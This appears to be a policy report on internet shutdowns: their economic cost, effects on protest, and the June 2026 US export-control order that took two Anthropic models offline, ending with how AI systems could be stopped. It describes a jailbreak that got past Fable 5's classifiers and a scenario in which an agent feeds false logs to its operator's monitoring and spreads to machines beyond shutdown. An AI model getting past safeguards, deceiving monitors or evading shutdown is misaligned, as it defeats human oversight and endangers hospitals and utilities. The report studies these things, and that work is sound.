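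Few people could use these arguments against the US government. The United States belongs to neither regional court system, and it ratified the Covenant with a declaration that people cannot enforce its rights directly in US courts. The Covenant also obliges each state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", which the US government has long read as excluding people abroad. The June 2026 order concerned foreign nationals, and those outside the United States would have found it hardest to rely on the Covenant.

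## What shutdowns cost, what they achieve, and whether cost restrains them

Human rights law requires a government to show that a shutdown's benefits outweigh its harms, but researchers have measured neither well. Published estimates of the worldwide economic damage from shutdowns in 2025 differ by a factor of more than 200. Studies of protest and violence mostly suggest that shutdowns fail to calm unrest, but researchers struggle to separate the effects of a shutdown from those of the unrest that led officials to order it.

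### How researchers estimate the economic cost

The simplest way to estimate a shutdown's cost is to multiply the country's output per day by the share of output that depends on the internet and by the number of days without service. In *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, West (2016) applied this method to 81 shutdowns in 19 countries between July 2015 and June 2016. He took the internet-dependent share from Boston Consulting Group estimates, which averaged 4.9% for developing countries. For regional shutdowns, he also multiplied by the share of the population affected. For blocks on free apps, he replaced the internet-dependent share with 0.23% of output, a figure from a study of what services such as Google and Facebook added to the US economy.

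West then added $1.54 for every dollar of direct loss, because an earlier study had estimated that each internet job supports 1.54 jobs elsewhere. This step, which multiplies the direct loss by 2.54, is probably the weakest. The ratio describes how many jobs depend on the internet in normal times, not how many stop when it fails for a day. A shop that can't take an online order on Monday may take it on Wednesday, and its suppliers may be unaffected. But West calls his total conservative because it leaves out lost taxes and business confidence.

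NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet disruptions, automates this calculation with its *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST). Users enter a country and a duration. For sub-Saharan Africa, the tool uses a separate model that allows for informal trade. In 2021, NetBlocks began raising the digital share for G20 countries by 10% for every year since the original data. This compounds to about 60% over five years, whether or not a country's digital economy has grown that fast.

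Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016) instead based its estimates on studies linking growth in internet use to growth in output. It put the daily loss per 10 million people at $23.6 million in highly connected countries, $6.6 million in moderately connected ones, and $0.6 million where fewer than 49% of people are online. In its examples, these losses come to 1.9%, 1% and 0.4% of a day's output. Halving internet speeds would cost about 0.15%. Facebook commissioned the report and had an interest in the result, but Deloitte warned that its figures may be an upper limit for very short shutdowns, because the underlying studies measured effects over longer periods.

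The Internet Society launched its NetLoss Calculator in 2023 to estimate the economic losses from shutdowns, using data from economies that had experienced them. *Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) describes a two-stage model. It first predicts shutdowns from earlier shutdowns, conflict, elections and the government's technical ability to cut access, then estimates how output, employment and foreign investment change with the predicted shutdowns. Using predictions is meant to avoid blaming a shutdown for the economic decline that led to it. But this works only if elections affect the economy solely by making shutdowns more likely, which is doubtful because a disputed vote can close shops and frighten investors while the internet stays on.

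Tagat and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal. When they controlled for COVID-19 cases, the link between shutdowns and income was no longer statistically significant. Some of their figures are also hard to believe. They put the cost of an extra day of shutdown at $86.58 per person, but average output in their sample was about $21,700 per person a year, or $59 a day. For India, they report a loss of $67.9 million a day in the main text and $8 billion in the appendix. They seem to have treated 0.003 as a proportion in the appendix but as percentage points in the main text, which makes it a hundred times smaller there.

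The current version of NetLoss produces much smaller estimates. In a worked example, Internet Society (2025) puts the cost of a ten-day total shutdown in India at $83 million, about 0.03% of what India would normally produce in ten days. West's figures for India imply about 14%. The NetLoss formula also multiplies the loss by the share of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional, which is 35% in the example. This step is difficult to justify because the cost of one blackout does not depend on how many other shutdowns were platform blocks.

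### Egypt's five days, calculated two ways

The estimated cost of Egypt's 2011 blackout depends heavily on the method used. The OECD, an economic research body whose members are mostly rich countries, estimated the loss at $18 million a day, or $90 million in all, according to Associated Press' *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). It also said that the blocked services made up 3–4% of Egypt's output, which implies that the economy produced $450–600 million a day. The table uses that range, a population of about 80 million and, because well under half of Egyptians were online, Deloitte's lowest band.

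| Method | Calculation | Loss over five days |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | $18 million × 5 days | $90 million |
| West, direct loss only | $450–600 million × 4.9% × 5 days | $110–147 million |
| West, with knock-on losses | Direct loss × 2.54 | $280–373 million |
| Deloitte | $0.6 million × 8 groups of 10 million × 5 days | $24 million |

The OECD's figure is close to West's estimate of the direct loss because both are a small percentage of output multiplied by time, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. CIPESA's *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet and mobile phone services* (2011) explains that the OECD counted only lost telecommunications and internet revenue, and left out damage to online shopping, tourism and call centres. The figure may be too high in one respect, since mobile companies restored voice calls after about a day but the OECD seems to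 have counted the full loss for all five days.

Deloitte's estimate depends heavily on which band a country is placed in. If Egypt had been in the middle band, the same calculation would have given $264 million, eleven times as much. None of these numbers comes from businesses' accounts or tax records, so they are estimates of what the loss might be if the assumptions hold. The highest is only about 0.17% of a year's output.

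### Why the yearly totals are so far apart

In January 2026 the Internet Society's dashboard put the output lost to shutdowns over the previous twelve months at $82.9 million worldwide. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* puts the cost at $19.7 billion, nearly 240 times as much. The Top10VPN website earns money from reviews of virtual private networks (VPNs).

Top10VPN recorded about 120,000 hours of disruption in 28 countries, while the Internet Society recorded 23,450 hours in 14 countries. Top10VPN counts overlapping restrictions separately, so a single country can have more hours of disruption than there are in a year. The difference in hours accounts for a factor of about five in the gap between their cost estimates. The remaining factor of about 46 comes from the average cost each assigns to an hour, which depends on the cost model and on which countries are counted.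 Top10VPN uses the COST model and the Internet Society uses NetLoss. For one day without internet in India, Tagat and colleagues estimated a cost of $1.43 billion using COST and $67.9 million using their own method.

Russia accounts for $11.9 billion of Top10VPN's total. That includes $3.73 billion for throttling that let only about the first 16 kilobytes of many foreign-hosted pages load. Top10VPN treated this as a complete loss of those services and called the result a "high-level approximation". The yearly increase built into COST probably also raises Russia's figure, because Russia belongs to the G20.

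Top10VPN's business gives it a reason to prefer large numbers, and its report recommends VPNs to readers. But its choice of tool, COST, was normal. Kreitem explains in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns* that the Internet Society helped launch COST and used it for its own estimates before NetLoss.

The true figure could be far from both totals. According to Tagat and colleagues, the World Bank estimated that Myanmar's shutdowns cost nearly $2.8 billion between February and December 2021. If that is right, a worldwide total of $83 million in a year looks far too low. However, Top10VPN also gives $2.8 billion for Myanmar in 2021, so the two figures may not be independent. Better evidence of serious harm comes from the World Bank's survey of companies, in which more than a third said limited internet access had severely constrained their business.

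Exam shutdowns would allow a more convincing estimate. Ministries schedule these shutdowns in advance, and the timing has little to do with wars or protests that would damage the economy anyway. Researchers could compare card payments or sales during a two-hour cut with those in the same hours on similar days, then check whether people made up the purchases later.

### Losses that output figures miss

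CircleID's *Quantifying Internet Shutdowns* (2023) reports two cases from Algeria, where the government has disrupted access during exams. Mehdi Dahhak, a sports journalist, said that a shutdown hampered his site's work and reduced its readership. Sarah Zahaf, who runs a tourism business, missed deadlines for booking tickets. A missed deadline is a permanent loss to the person who misses it, but it may not show up in national figures because the customer can book with someone else.

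Tagat and colleagues found that unemployment was about 2.2 percentage points higher when their model predicted a shutdown. The difference was clear for men but statistically uncertain for women. Like their other results, this is only an association, and it seems very large for events that mostly last a day or less. The instability that leads to shutdowns probably explains part of the difference.

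Medical harm is harder to express in money, because a late ambulance or a missed call to a specialist barely changes a country's output, even if somebody dies. In March 2015, Pakistan ordered operators to switch off mobile service within five kilometres of a military parade near Islamabad. West reports that the cut affected a major hospital and an airport, but does not estimate what happened to patients. The alerts that people in Izhevsk missed before the 2025 drone strike show roughly what is at stake, though nobody can say how many lives they would have saved.

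The same problem arises over a longer period in schooling. Kashmir's pupils had no fast mobile internet when COVID-19 closed their schools. Any loss of learning will affect their earnings years after the period a cost calculator covers.

Repeated shutdowns may also weaken trust. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre argue that people who come to see the internet as unreliable will rely on it less, which would hold back economic and social development. The OECD warned that Egypt would find it harder to attract foreign companies. Tagat and colleagues found no statistically significant link between shutdowns and foreign investment, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

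### Cairo on 28 January 2011

Egypt's blackout failed to stop the protests, and the political scientist Navid Hassanpour argues that it helped them spread. His *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (2017) compares 25 January, the first day of protest, with 28 January, the first full day of the blackout. He uses dozens of emails that organisers sent before the protests began and follows the first day minute by minute. The Cairo protests stayed in and around Tahrir Square until the 28th, when they broke out all over the city. By 6 p.m. that day, the police were overwhelmed and the government had called in the army.

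Hassanpour gave three explanations in a 2011 draft quoted by Poynter (2011). The blackout drew in people who had taken no interest in the unrest, because it affected them too. It forced people to meet in person, which put more of them on the streets. It also broke one centrally coordinated protest into many local ones, which the police found harder to contain.

The draft supports this with a model of how protests grow. As Slee (2011) describes it, each person joins once enough of their contacts have joined, and a few people will protest even if nobody else does. Suppose someone will go out only if half of their contacts do. Online, they may see a hundred friends, nearly all at home, and stay at home too. If the network goes down and they can see only six neighbours, three of whom are in the street, they will join. In the model, a blackout can therefore increase protest, but it can also reduce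 it if the neighbours are less willing to protest than the online friends.

Gerbaudo, in *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'*, likewise argues that the blackout mobilised people and treats 28 January as the tipping point of the revolution. The timing fits, but the crowds that day might have been just as large with the internet on. Organisers had already planned the 28th as a major day of protest. MERIP's *Revolution and Counter-Revolution in the Egyptian Media* (2011) describes instructions on where to gather, what to wear and how to defend against riot police. Readers were asked to pass them on by email or on paper, because Facebook and Twitter were under surveillance. The surprising size of the first protest had also shown undecided people that they would not be alone.

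The comparison is also weak because the government had already cut mobile service around Tahrir Square on the 25th, so that day was not a clean example of protest with working phones. Hassanpour's case is strongest on the narrower point that people could organise a mass protest across a city of many millions during a blackout. It is much less certain that the blackout made the protest bigger.

### India and Syria

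India offers many more cases. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) compared shutdowns there with records of collective action and found them much more strongly associated with increases in violent action than in non-violent action. Rydzak's explanation is that a peaceful march needs much more coordination than a riot, so people who lose phone service may turn from marching to rioting. Shutdowns sometimes disrupted peaceful protest, but this effect was "highly inconsistent". When the state used violence during a shutdown, non-violent action increased.

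Rydzak expected a protest's structure to matter, but found only weak effects for both organised and leaderless protests. The farmers' protest of 2020–21 suggests that a well-organised movement can at least survive shutdowns. For *Digital Barricades and Blackouts*, Madapathi (2024) interviewed participants in the protest, which continued for more than a year despite shutdowns and other police measures. The government eventually repealed the three farm laws the protesters opposed. The interviews show how people coped, but can't establish whether the movement would have won sooner with reliable internet.

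If Rydzak is right, shutdowns are worst at the purpose Indian officials most often give for them. A ban on mobile data may stop a rumour from spreading but leave a crowd angrier, less informed and without organisers who could calm it. His results are averages, so they don't rule out that some shutdowns prevented killings.

Syria's shutdowns happened during a civil war in which the government was killing large numbers of people. In research published in 2015, the political scientist Anita Gohdes found that government forces committed more documented killings during national internet outages than at other times, especially in areas where they were fighting armed opponents. She also used overlapping casualty lists to estimate the number of unrecorded killings. The share of killings that went unrecorded did not rise during outages, which suggests that the government used outages more as part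 of military operations than to hide deaths. Her later work found that state killings were more indiscriminate where people had little internet access and more targeted where they had good access, probably because online activity helped the government identify its opponents.

Gohdes's findings complicate the usual argument that governments shut down the internet to conceal abuse. People may die during a shutdown because the army has chosen that moment to attack, and the shutdown may help it by disrupting the other side's communications.

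### The problem of cause and effect

Officials cut service when they see or expect serious unrest, so violence would often be higher during shutdowns even if shutdowns had no effect. Suppose a state cuts service in its ten tensest districts, and riots follow in five of them but in only two of the other 90. If eight of the ten would have had riots otherwise, the shutdown prevented riots in three districts, yet simply comparing the two groups would make it look harmful.

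There is some direct evidence that unrest leads to shutdowns. Tagat and colleagues found that one additional reported riot was associated with a rise of roughly 3.4% in the likelihood of a shutdown, though the relationship was statistically weak. Timing can also make shutdowns look more effective than they are. If officials act when a riot is at its worst, it will probably be smaller the next day anyway.

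Studies can reduce this problem by comparing places that were equally tense beforehand, but researchers rarely know what officials knew. Studying accidental outages would help, because storms and cable damage occur whether or not a protest is planned. Tagat and colleagues plan to use such outages to study economic effects, and the same approach could work for protests. It would still miss the anger people feel when they know their government cut them off on purpose.

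That anger mattered in Nepal, where the government banned 26 platforms that had not registered under its rules for four days in September 2025. The ban gave people a new and very visible grievance, and they could still organise against it because TikTok, which had registered, and the rest of the internet still worked.

Nepal shows that a platform ban can set off unrest as well as respond to it, a possibility that studies of shutdowns ordered during riots tend to miss. Corruption and police violence also drove the protests, so the case doesn't show that a ban alone brings down a government.

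### Does cost restrain governments?

Alp Toker, the founder of NetBlocks, told Index on Censorship that appeals to free expression don't always have the impact they should, but that "financial figures make authorities listen". NetBlocks estimated that a shutdown in Sri Lanka cost $30 million and says the figure supported campaigners there, but gives no evidence that it changed an official's decision. In 2011, Network Computing's *Egypt Takes $90 Million Hit From Internet Blackout* quoted a stronger claim, that governments of technically developed countries could no longer cut communications without significant economic cost and political pressure.

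Cost seems to influence how governments shut down the internet. Of the shutdowns that the Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre reviewed for 2019 to 2025, 70.8% lasted a day or less, and most were regional. During exams in 2025, Jordan blocked messaging apps for no more than 90 minutes at a time and only from a few mobile masts near exam centres, according to Top10VPN, which left these blocks out of its totals because they cost so little. In Delhi in 2026, authorities suspended mobile internet and used signal jammers around protest sites, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's CJP Protests Meet Internet Shutdowns and Pervasive Surveillance*. A cut of that size would have a low estimated cost under any of the estimation methods, although it can silence a protest almost completely.

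There is much less evidence that cost stops governments from ordering shutdowns at all. KeepItOn's count reached a record in 2025, and Tagat and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of a shutdown was an earlier one in the same country, so governments that have already borne the cost of a shutdown are more likely than others to order another. This doesn't prove that cost is irrelevant, because the same countries may keep having crises, and some governments may have considered a shutdown and privately decided against it.

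The sums are small compared with what a ruler may fear losing. By the highest estimate in the table, Egypt's government gave up 0.17% of a year's output trying to stay in power. Routine shutdowns cost even less. In 2023 NetLoss put the cost of a four-hour exam shutdown in Iraq at $1.6 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Tool Measures Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns* (2023). West's figures for Iraq in 2015–16 imply a cost of nearly $13 million for the same duration. An education ministry could easily use the lower estimate to argue that shutdowns are worth the cost, so publishing cost estimates may not always help the campaigners who rely on them.

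The people who order a shutdown also rarely pay for it. Kreitem notes that telecom companies suffer some of the most direct losses, and their customers bear many of the others. But operators sometimes benefit. In 2016 Saudi Arabia and Morocco blocked free calls on apps such as WhatsApp and Skype. Saudi news reports attributed the block there mainly to the operators' lost revenue, while Morocco's regulator said the calls did not meet its legal requirements. West estimated the damage at $465 million in Saudi Arabia and $320 million in Morocco. The losses were spread in small amounts over millions of users, while a few companies stood to gain a lot.

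Exemptions shift the burden further. Egypt kept the stock exchange connected for most of its blackout, Myanmar's junta restored local banks' apps early, and Iran gave approved businesses access while the public went without. These exemptions protect people, who can soon run short of food and wages if banks stop working. But they also spare the companies best able to complain to ministers. The war may largely explain why Iran's 2026 shutdown lasted so much longer than Egypt's, but Iran could not have continued for so long if its banks and ministries had depended on the global internet.

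The economic estimates also capture little of the political risk. By West's formula for blocked apps, a four-day block would cost an economy of Nepal's size, roughly $43 billion a year, less than $3 million. Nepal's prime minister lost his office after such a block, a loss that no calculator includes. Other leaders may well remember that longer than any dollar estimate, although they could conclude that Nepal should have cut the whole internet instead of only the platforms.

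The Egyptian court award against Mubarak and two of his ministers would have given later officials a personal reason to care about the economic cost of a shutdown, but a higher court annulled the award.

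## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

Egypt, Myanmar and India shut down networks under telecommunications laws that gave officials emergency powers over operators. The United States had no such law for AI models in June 2026. When officials decided that two of Anthropic's models were too dangerous to leave online, they used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of those controls on a particular frontier model.

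### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to the public, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each exchange and blocked requests that looked like dangerous cybersecurity work.

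Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way past those safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had first mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and that he told Bessent he was also worried about other labs' frontier models. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

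On Friday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with senior officials, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to a "foreign person" anywhere, meaning anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The restriction also covered foreign persons on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

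Lutnick may have wanted Americans to lose service, rather than the loss being an accident of poor technical controls. The blogger thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Amodei told Lutnick the terms meant the company could not offer the model. "That's the point," Lutnick replied, according to people familiar with the call.

### How the "is informed" letter works

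The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

BIS can impose a control by publishing a rule that applies to everyone and inviting comments, which takes time. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which binds that company immediately and does not have to be public. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

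Bloomberg made the letter to Anthropic public on 16 June. Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, allows a licence requirement when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

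The second provision does not fit the order well, since it concerns a short list of countries and Lutnick barred nationals of every foreign country. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

### Whether using a model is an export

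More basically, Anthropic may not have been exporting anything, since a user abroad receives only the model's answers. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the user receives neither the underlying technology nor the source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such use under the controls. This suggests that BIS did not already have the power to restrict it.

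The deemed-export rule has a similar gap, because it applies only when someone releases technology or source code, and a Fable 5 user never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology.

Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign labs do this. The Harvard essay questions this argument because the regulations exempt finished software from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it.

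Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to build a controlled hacking tool. But Lutnick's letter covered the models, not particular answers. To use this theory to defend a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block such answers, so the legal case would depend on facts the two sides dispute. A control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend, but it would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, not ordinary users.

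Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He seems right, at least about remote use.

### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the government's fullest public account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. According to Tom's Hardware, he said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". A White House official told Politico that officials had taken Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". They had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb and were baffled that he would not take the model down.

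Anthropic said the bypass was narrow. It described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. In a later post, the company said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It then gave the same tasks to other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit.

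Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts argued in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

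Anthropic's evidence is much more specific than the government's. Anthropic named the models it had tested and described what they produced, whereas the government disclosed no specific national-security finding (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they can't show what the same technique might have achieved against harder targets. Officials may have worried more that a safeguard had failed on such a capable model than about these particular flaws.

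The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic said there was no begging, only a 90-minute deadline to take the models down, with no details of the threat. Both accounts could be partly right, because an Anthropic source told Axios that the deadline came in a 1 p.m. call, which left more than four hours for argument before the letter arrived. Politico reports that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model. Officials could easily have taken that as a refusal, although Anthropic's side denies refusing to resolve the problem.

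### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that later talks went more smoothly because co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei took a hands-off role.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and extended this to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* puts the list at around 100 organisations. Fable 5 stayed barred until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and it returned worldwide the next day.

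*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick based the decision on three commitments. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The company also trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. However, it flags more harmless coding requests.

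Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted. That would weaken the case for the order but not refute it, because strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. Anthropic is also an interested party, and its post summarizes CAISI's view without quoting a CAISI report.

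### The charge of retaliation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use its models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked parts of these measures, and the government appealed. The law firm Jones Walker reports that Lin accepted Anthropic's argument that the government had retaliated against its speech, but that an appeals panel in a parallel case gave this argument less weight.

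Some officials' remarks in June make it easier to suspect retaliation. Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), another official said that everybody had called the company a bad actor and that those who wanted to give it a chance were having doubts. The government also imposed no similar controls on other developers, although Anthropic's tests suggested their models could do what Amazon had reported.

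Sacks and a White House official denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the government singled out one company. The administration had worked with Anthropic for months on releasing Mythos, and it lifted the order within three weeks. Officials who mainly wanted to punish the company could have kept the order much longer.

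The White House had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the order, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation that the White House said had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's side says it cut off the organisation, a telecoms company, without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said suspicions of Chinese access were part of the reason for the order, though Anthropic says officials did not raise this in their calls about it.

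That concern would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released with fewer safeguards. The concern would also explain why Mythos 5 came back first, to a list of users the government had approved.

The public evidence that officials distrusted Anthropic is stronger than the evidence that they intended to punish it. That distrust may well have made them quicker to issue an order, but nobody outside the government has seen the internal discussions or the NSA's assessment. Lin's ruling concerned the Pentagon's conduct, so it cannot establish Lutnick's motives.

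### The order as a shutdown power

The legal trigger was a risk of use by foreign military intelligence, but nobody had defined how serious a jailbreak must be to create that risk. Anthropic, like the R Street Institute, objects that such a standard could apply to any developer. It has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A government could use such a scale, but it would need its own testers to apply it because developers have an interest in low scores.

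Lutnick gave Anthropic legal citations but no facts, and customers had no warning. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent him a letter with 12 questions about his evidence and the criteria for ending the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the 2018 Act requires for controls on emerging technology. One of the four, Ted Lieu, later proposed the AI Kill Switch Act.

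Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He contrasted "is informed" letters with ordinary licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. This distinction does not clearly answer the lawmakers' question about emerging technology. He also said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a lawmaker asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

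No court reviewed the order either. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it overturned but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, which represented the company. The eighteen-day outage disrupted customers but ended before a court could rule on whether the government could issue such an order again.

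The order was far broader than the stated danger required. It affected even the NSA, which was using the latest Mythos model. Britain asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies, and the administration refused. Licensing Mythos 5 for trusted organisations from the start would have kept the model available to people defending important systems, and the list of 26 June shows this was possible.

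The order had no end date, and Lutnick published no test that Anthropic had to pass to get it lifted. Perez sees some merit in how access returned in stages, tied to evidence about the safeguards, because most legal provisions on stopping AI neglect how a system should restart. But Anthropic had to negotiate those stages. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Spencer Fane points out that the final letter provided no notice, hearing or appeal if Commerce did so.

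The threat of another order now affects other developers. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that invited companies to submit frontier models for testing before release and expressly did not require licensing. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not submit their models. OpenAI had already limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners at the government's request.

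## How an AI model can be switched off and the laws proposed to require it

Anthropic carried out the June 2026 order by switching off its own models. That works while a model runs only on machines the developer controls. If a customer holds a copy, or an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) has spread to other machines, someone else has to stop it. The bills now before Congress mostly concern what officials could order developers to do, so they fit models on developers' own machines much better than models running elsewhere.

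### Where a model can be stopped

Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe several levels at which someone could interrupt an AI system. Someone other than the developer may control a given level, and a stop at any level can be narrow or broad. A data centre operator, for example, can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The table combines these levels with Colgan and colleagues' reasons why a shutdown might fail.

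| Level | Who controls it | What else a broad stop affects | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Developer | Customers who did nothing wrong | An agent may hold accounts or passwords that nobody knows about |
| Inference | Developer | Every product built on the model | Copies may be running on machines the developer does not control |
| Network | Internet carriers, exchange points, data centre operators | Other services on the same connections | One missed route can keep the system online |
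| Cloud | Cloud company | The customer's other software | The agent may have accounts with other providers |
| Data centre | Its operator, or the electricity company | Other customers in the building | The operator may refuse or be unreachable, and backup power may take over |
| Chip | Usually the data centre operator | Little if it is one chip, a great deal if it is thousands | The system may also be running on other chips |

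Blocking an account or an internet address may be enough to stop a criminal from misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several broader measures at once, and therefore more people to coordinate them.

Stopping inference is usually the simplest way to stop a hosted model completely. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure excludes the time it takes to notice the problem, which may be much longer, given how many simulated attacks Anthropic's monitoring missed.

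Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer cannot shut down an agent built on its model. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and gives the firm false logs so that its monitoring shows nothing. The developer's licence restricts what the firm may build, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines. If the private companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court, which takes time.

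The machines could also be hard to find. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it can be done at more sites, which are smaller and less visible. If an agent can move to new machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power probably won't work.

Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, thinks a local cutoff is technically trivial but a global one "almost impossible". Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested building a control into each data centre chip, which would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. This could stop copies of a model that no developer controls, as long as they ran on such chips. But a fault in the signal, or an attack on it, could stop every system that relied on those chips, which might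 create a worse emergency than the one the control was meant to end.

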